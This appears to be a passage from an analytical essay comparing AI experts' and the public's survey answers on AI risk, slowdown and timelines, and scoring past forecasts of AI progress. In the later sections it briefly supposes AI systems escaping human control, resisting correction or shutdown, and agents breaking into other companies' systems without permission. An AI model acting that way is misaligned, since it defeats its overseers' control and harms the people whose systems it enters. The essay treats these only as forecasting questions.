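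Even in this group, answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half fell between 14 and 50 percent. Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, but doubted that disempowerment would necessarily be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. AI Impacts also uses "disempowerment" in its extinction question, so some of its respondents may have been just as unsure what the term covers.

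In the third survey, the October Cybernews poll, more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, Alliancy reports. Respondents had to have published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, and Playtech notes that preprints counted. Preprints don't go through peer review, so this requirement is easier to meet than publishing in one of the leading conferences or journals on ESPAI's list.

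In December 2024, 51 percent of the researchers in ESPAI put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. The Cybernews poll shows no sign that the break-ins and public warnings of 2026 made researchers more pessimistic, although its sample of about 100 has a margin of error of ten points either way. As in ESPAI, more researchers expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good than bad. According to Playtech, 48.5 percent expected it to be very or fairly good, and 29 percent expected it to be bad.

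The result that drew attention was that nearly 40 percent of the researchers wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7 percent wanted to suspend it temporarily, about 55 percent in all. Given the margin of error, the true share could be a little under half. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same survey as a sign that unease is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. But ESPAI had found unease well beyond that group years earlier.

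The Cybernews figure is still about 20 points higher than the closest ESPAI figure. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34 percent of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent said faster, and 29 percent chose the current speed. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The wording might, because AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole and told researchers to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, while Cybernews asked about the most powerful models. Opinion may also have changed after the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown.

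The public gave a similar answer at about the same time. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. About a third were unsure or didn't answer, and about four in five of those with an opinion favored slowing down.

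The public seems much more willing than researchers to stop altogether. Between 45 and 51 percent of people in each of the six countries in the POLITICO poll supported a pause, compared with 15.7 percent of researchers in the Cybernews survey. The answer options probably exaggerate this gap. Public First had people choose between pausing and continuing, so anyone who wanted more caution had to pick a pause, whereas Cybernews also let researchers choose to slow down.

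## Why the two groups differ, and whose forecasts have held up

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the American public. They may expect more benefits from it, worry less about its dangers, or understand it better. There is some data on each explanation. Enough old forecasts can also now be checked to show who has predicted AI progress well, though few of them came from the public.

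### Different expectations of benefit

In 2024, McClain and colleagues asked both groups about their general attitude to AI and about particular dangers. "Highly concerned" in the table means extremely or very concerned.

| Pew question | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
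| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

The first three rows show a very large difference in mood, but the gap in worry varies too much from one danger to another for mood alone to explain it. The public is more worried than the experts about jobs by 31 points, the two groups are equally worried about bias, and the experts are slightly more worried about inaccurate information. Only about one in ten people in either group expected AI to be good for elections. On one question about work, the experts were more pessimistic, with 62 percent expecting fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

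People apparently judge each effect of AI separately, so their general mood about AI is a poor guide to what they think about superhuman AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that some of the public's anxiety concerns "Terminator scenarios," but that people also fear AI will make their children less curious and worse at critical thinking. A parent with the second fear may still believe that AI will never be smarter than a good teacher.

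An optimist's views are just as hard to guess. Someone who gives AI a 90 percent chance of curing diseases and a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster could reasonably tell Pew that AI's effect will be positive. In the 2023 ESPAI, nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Expectations of benefit therefore explain the difference in mood fairly well, but explain much less of the difference over serious harm. The share who were more concerned than excited was 36 percentage points higher among the public than among the experts, but the share who expected major harm to humans was only 15 points higher.

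### Does the public weigh risk more heavily?

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can agree about the risks and benefits of AI and still disagree about its value. They surveyed 1,110 members of the public in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany and the Netherlands. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026.

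The team wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI will do or be in ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat." Each person saw a random 15 of them and rated how likely, how risky and how beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, on which zero is the midpoint. The preprint of August 2025 gives these averages:

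| Average over all 71 scenarios | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +13 | +25 |
| Risk | +35 | +19 |
| Benefit | −5 | +15 |
| Overall value | −20 | −4 |

Brauner and colleagues' comparison of the scenarios gives little support to their conclusion that experts "discount risk more heavily relative to benefit" than the public does. For each group, they fitted a formula that predicts a scenario's overall value from its perceived risk and benefit. Ten extra points of risk lower the predicted value by about the same amount in both groups, 4.8 points among experts and 5.0 among the public. Ten extra points of benefit raise it by 8.0 points among experts and 7.1 among the public, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

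They also ran a test on the two groups together and took its significant result as evidence of different trade-offs. But the test used the same weights for risk and benefit in both groups and let only their starting points differ. The result was that the public values a scenario about eight points *more* favorably than experts who see the same risk and benefit in it.

Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula shows how much the weighing matters. The predicted value is −7.0 − 0.483 × 34.7 + 0.795 × (−5.2), or about −28, while the public's actual average was −20. So if the public had weighed risks and benefits exactly as the experts did, it would have liked these futures even less. The two groups reach different overall judgments almost entirely because they see different amounts of risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues also compared individual people instead of scenarios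 and again concluded that risk counts for less among experts, so the weights may differ somewhat, but that can't be the main explanation.

### The same questions about superhuman AI

Some of the study's 71 scenarios are about superhuman AI, the values AI acts on and loss of control, and both groups rated the same wording. These ratings are more useful here than the study's main conclusions, which barely cover them. The table shows how likely each group thought these scenarios were.

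| In ten years, AI … | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +30 | +25 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | −6 |
| acts according to moral concepts | −32 | +11 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |

When asked about control of AI, the public leaned toward thinking that people will lose it within ten years, and the experts leaned the other way. The two groups differed in the same direction on Pew's questions about AI thinking on its own and causing major harm, but neither question mentioned control.

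The two groups also differed by 43 points on whether AI will act morally. This question offers the closest thing to a matched comparison on alignment, but the match is loose. An AI system could follow moral rules that most people reject, and some respondents may have been thinking only of a chatbot that declines to write an insult.

Only about 25 experts and 235 members of the public rated each scenario, and with so few experts, chance could fairly easily produce a gap of 20 points. Chance might account for the 24-point gap on intelligence, but it is a poor explanation for the gaps of 35 points or more on the last four scenarios. The scenarios also had a ten-year limit, so an expert who expects people to lose control of AI in 2045 would rate that scenario as unlikely.

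Both groups thought that losing control would be very bad. The experts gave it an overall value of −51 and the public −46. Experts who seem relaxed about it therefore do care about it, but mostly doubt that it will happen soon.

The public expected faster progress than researchers did in 2018, but slower progress than experts did in 2026. The ratings also support one explanation for this, that people expect sweeping changes early and concrete achievements late. The public rated 21 of the 71 scenarios likelier than the experts did, including most of those in which AI surpasses or threatens people. The experts usually expected more on practical matters. For instance, they rated the likelihood of AI carrying out medical diagnoses at +79, while the public rated it at +47.

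One exception is self-driving cars, which are as concrete as anything on the list, yet the public was slightly more confident about them than the experts were. But the contrast appears between answers to the same survey, so neither the eight-year gap nor a change of pollster can explain it. The type of question probably accounts for at least part of the reversal.

### Does the public misunderstand AI?

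In the 2023 ESPAI, 55 percent of researchers said that concerns about AI's future risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. If they are right, people who know more about AI should worry less.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI see less risk in it. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which computer science students trusted AI more and saw less risk in it than the general public did, and another in which people with more technical competence trusted it more. They also cite Lee and colleagues, who found that people who knew more about ChatGPT considered it riskier. Among specialists, Field found that those who knew more about AI safety had less confidence in an off switch as a safeguard, and researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a higher probability than other researchers did.

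These results are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how today's systems work may make people less afraid of them, while knowing the arguments about future systems goes with more fear. Someone can know how to train a model without having read any argument about why it might resist correction, so a researcher who blames public worry on ignorance could be unfamiliar with the arguments behind some of it.

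AI experts also disagree widely among themselves. In Pew's surveys, male experts were 27 percentage points more likely than female experts to expect AI to be good for the country, compared with a 10-point gap between men and women in the general public. Differences in knowledge about AI seem unlikely to explain the gap among experts. Employers also seem to matter. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. Company staff may know their firms better, or they may find it awkward to distrust their employers.

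Self-selection could produce much the same pattern as knowledge. People who find a technology exciting are more likely to make a career of it, and would be more hopeful than average even if they learned nothing on the job. None of these surveys tracked people from before they entered the field, so they can't separate the effect of self-selection from that of knowledge.

Experts and the public have also disagreed about other technologies, and not always for lack of knowledge. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2007 comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, in which the differences reflected people's values as well as their knowledge. Attitudes and moral views shaped people's sense of the risk from nuclear waste more than knowledge did. Residents of areas at risk from hurricanes often agree with the experts, perhaps because they have lived through hurricanes, but nobody has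 experienced superhuman AI, including the people who build AI systems.

The word "misunderstanding" also implies an agreed view, but researchers don't have one on timing. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, 46 percent said "a moderate amount" and 10 percent said "a lot."

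### Experts and superforecasters on AI progress

Knowing a subject and predicting it are separate skills, and Grace and colleagues admit that their respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting. The best test so far is the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on them.

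Four of those questions were about AI. Three were about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which are sets of test questions on mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

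| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than there was. The experts did better, giving the actual results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. But four questions are a small test, and these four are not really independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four results, so anyone who didn't predict that would have done badly on all four.

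The experts' better AI forecasts may owe something to a general readiness to expect breakthroughs. In the same tournament, they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tons that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

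Across all resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat the very simple rules of assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a reason to trust a survey's combined figure more than any one famous researcher's date. But the median still wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

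Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, LEAP asked its panel what the best AI would score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 percent by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

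That conclusion is probably right, but this result is weak evidence for it. A commenter on the article points out that the set contained only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, so the experts' forecast of 14 percent was about three problems too low. The commenter also notes that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, although none had solved more than one. This result and the four from the tournament are more persuasive together than any of them alone, because all five errors were in the same direction.

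A quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected much more than the median, predicting that AI would reach at least 60 percent on the programming problems by 2030. The institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and see what else they believe.

### The older ESPAI forecasts

Some of ESPAI's forecasts are also old enough to check. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the predictions researchers made in 2016 about narrow tasks. By his count, the researchers had expected nine milestones to be met by early 2023, and ten were.

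A group can correctly predict how many milestones will be met but be wrong about which ones, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave each milestone and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the milestone was met and 0 if it wasn't. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the milestone is met and 0.64 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

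The researchers scored 0.21, only a little better than if they had always answered 50 percent, so Levermore's description of this as a fairly good job seems generous. They seem to have judged the overall timing of progress better than which milestones would be reached. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had predicted that everything would take one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. They therefore showed no strong tendency to expect progress too early or too late.

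This record is better than the tournament's, but the two checks cover different periods. Levermore's check ends in March 2023, and the results that most surprised the tournament's forecasters came later. His judgments about which milestones had been reached were also partly subjective, and he later changed his mind about two, which made the researchers' score slightly worse.

The researchers' forecast for HLMI will be much harder to score. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, so neither outcome would show that their forecast was wrong.

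### Scored forecasts from the public

Scored forecasts from ordinary people are rare. The clearest result comes from the tournament, whose organizers also collected forecasts from a sample of educated members of the public. This group did much worse than both the superforecasters and the experts. Its score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put a typical member at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

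That score covers all the subjects in the tournament, and the institute's summary doesn't give a separate score for AI. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so people who overestimate rare dangers would have scored badly. The result therefore gives more reason to distrust the public's estimates for unlikely events such as extinction than its view of how quickly AI will improve.

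Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has also scored its users on AI. More than 2,000 people made 10,497 forecasts on 64 yes-or-no AI questions that now have answers, and the combined forecasts clearly beat naive guessing. But people who forecast online for fun are not a random sample of the public, so this mostly shows that amateurs who choose to forecast AI can do it reasonably well.

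In the American public's best-known forecast about superhuman AI, Zhang and Dafoe's median respondent gave human-level machines (HLMI) a 54 percent chance of existing by 2028. AI researchers have given much later dates in every ESPAI wave. If such machines arrive by 2028, the public will have been closer than the researchers on the most important question either group answered.

That wouldn't show that the public understood AI better, because a person who had no idea when the machines would arrive might well have said about 50 percent for 2028. The public's more detailed forecasts are less promising. In LEAP, it has expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of questions, and the experts themselves have tended to expect too little. If the experts' forecasts keep proving too low, the public will do worse than them when LEAP scores these questions. It won't do worse on every question,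 though. The public gave a 50 percent chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time staff would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2031. The experts' date was a year later, and the superforecasters' was two years later.

### Why a good record on capabilities proves little about control

The tournament's accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the inaccurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, compared the groups' estimates of long-term dangers, and found correlations that were all close to zero. This gives little reason to put more trust in the people who predicted AI's test scores best when they also predict whether AI will escape control.

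The check is limited because most of the resolved questions were about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices, so it could miss a link between forecasting AI well and fearing it. As a group, the tournament's experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, and its AI experts gave extinction from AI eight times the superforecasters' probability. This could support an argument that the better-informed group is more frightened, but the two groups differ in many ways, and the institute is right to call the evidence limited.

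A more basic problem is that forecasters have no past trend to extend when predicting whether a system more capable than people will share human aims or let people switch it off. They can predict test scores largely by extending a trend, and the simple trend rule did very well in the tournament. A forecaster who correctly expected AI to win an Olympiad medal was right about how well AI would do mathematics, but the medal is no evidence about what the same system would do if an engineer tried to shut it down.

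Forecasts of progress matter indirectly, because people's estimates of the danger depend on how fast they expect AI to advance. LEAP's median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Suppose an expert with those views gives slow progress a 75 percent chance and rapid progress 25 percent, ignoring anything in between. Her overall estimate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10, or 4 percent. If she learns that she has been underestimating AI and reverses the two probabilities, her estimate doubles to 8 percent, but this correction doesn't show whether the 2 and 10 percent estimates were right.

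If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it, so forecasts of smaller failures are a better test. The institute could ask its panelists, for example, how many times in the next year an AI developer will report that its agents broke into another company's systems without permission. After a few years of such questions, the institute would have a record of who is good at predicting failures of control.

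LEAP already includes one forecast of harm that can be scored, on whether AI will cause a disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public thought such a disaster much less likely than the experts and superforecasters did, so if one happens, the public's forecast will have been the least accurate of the three.
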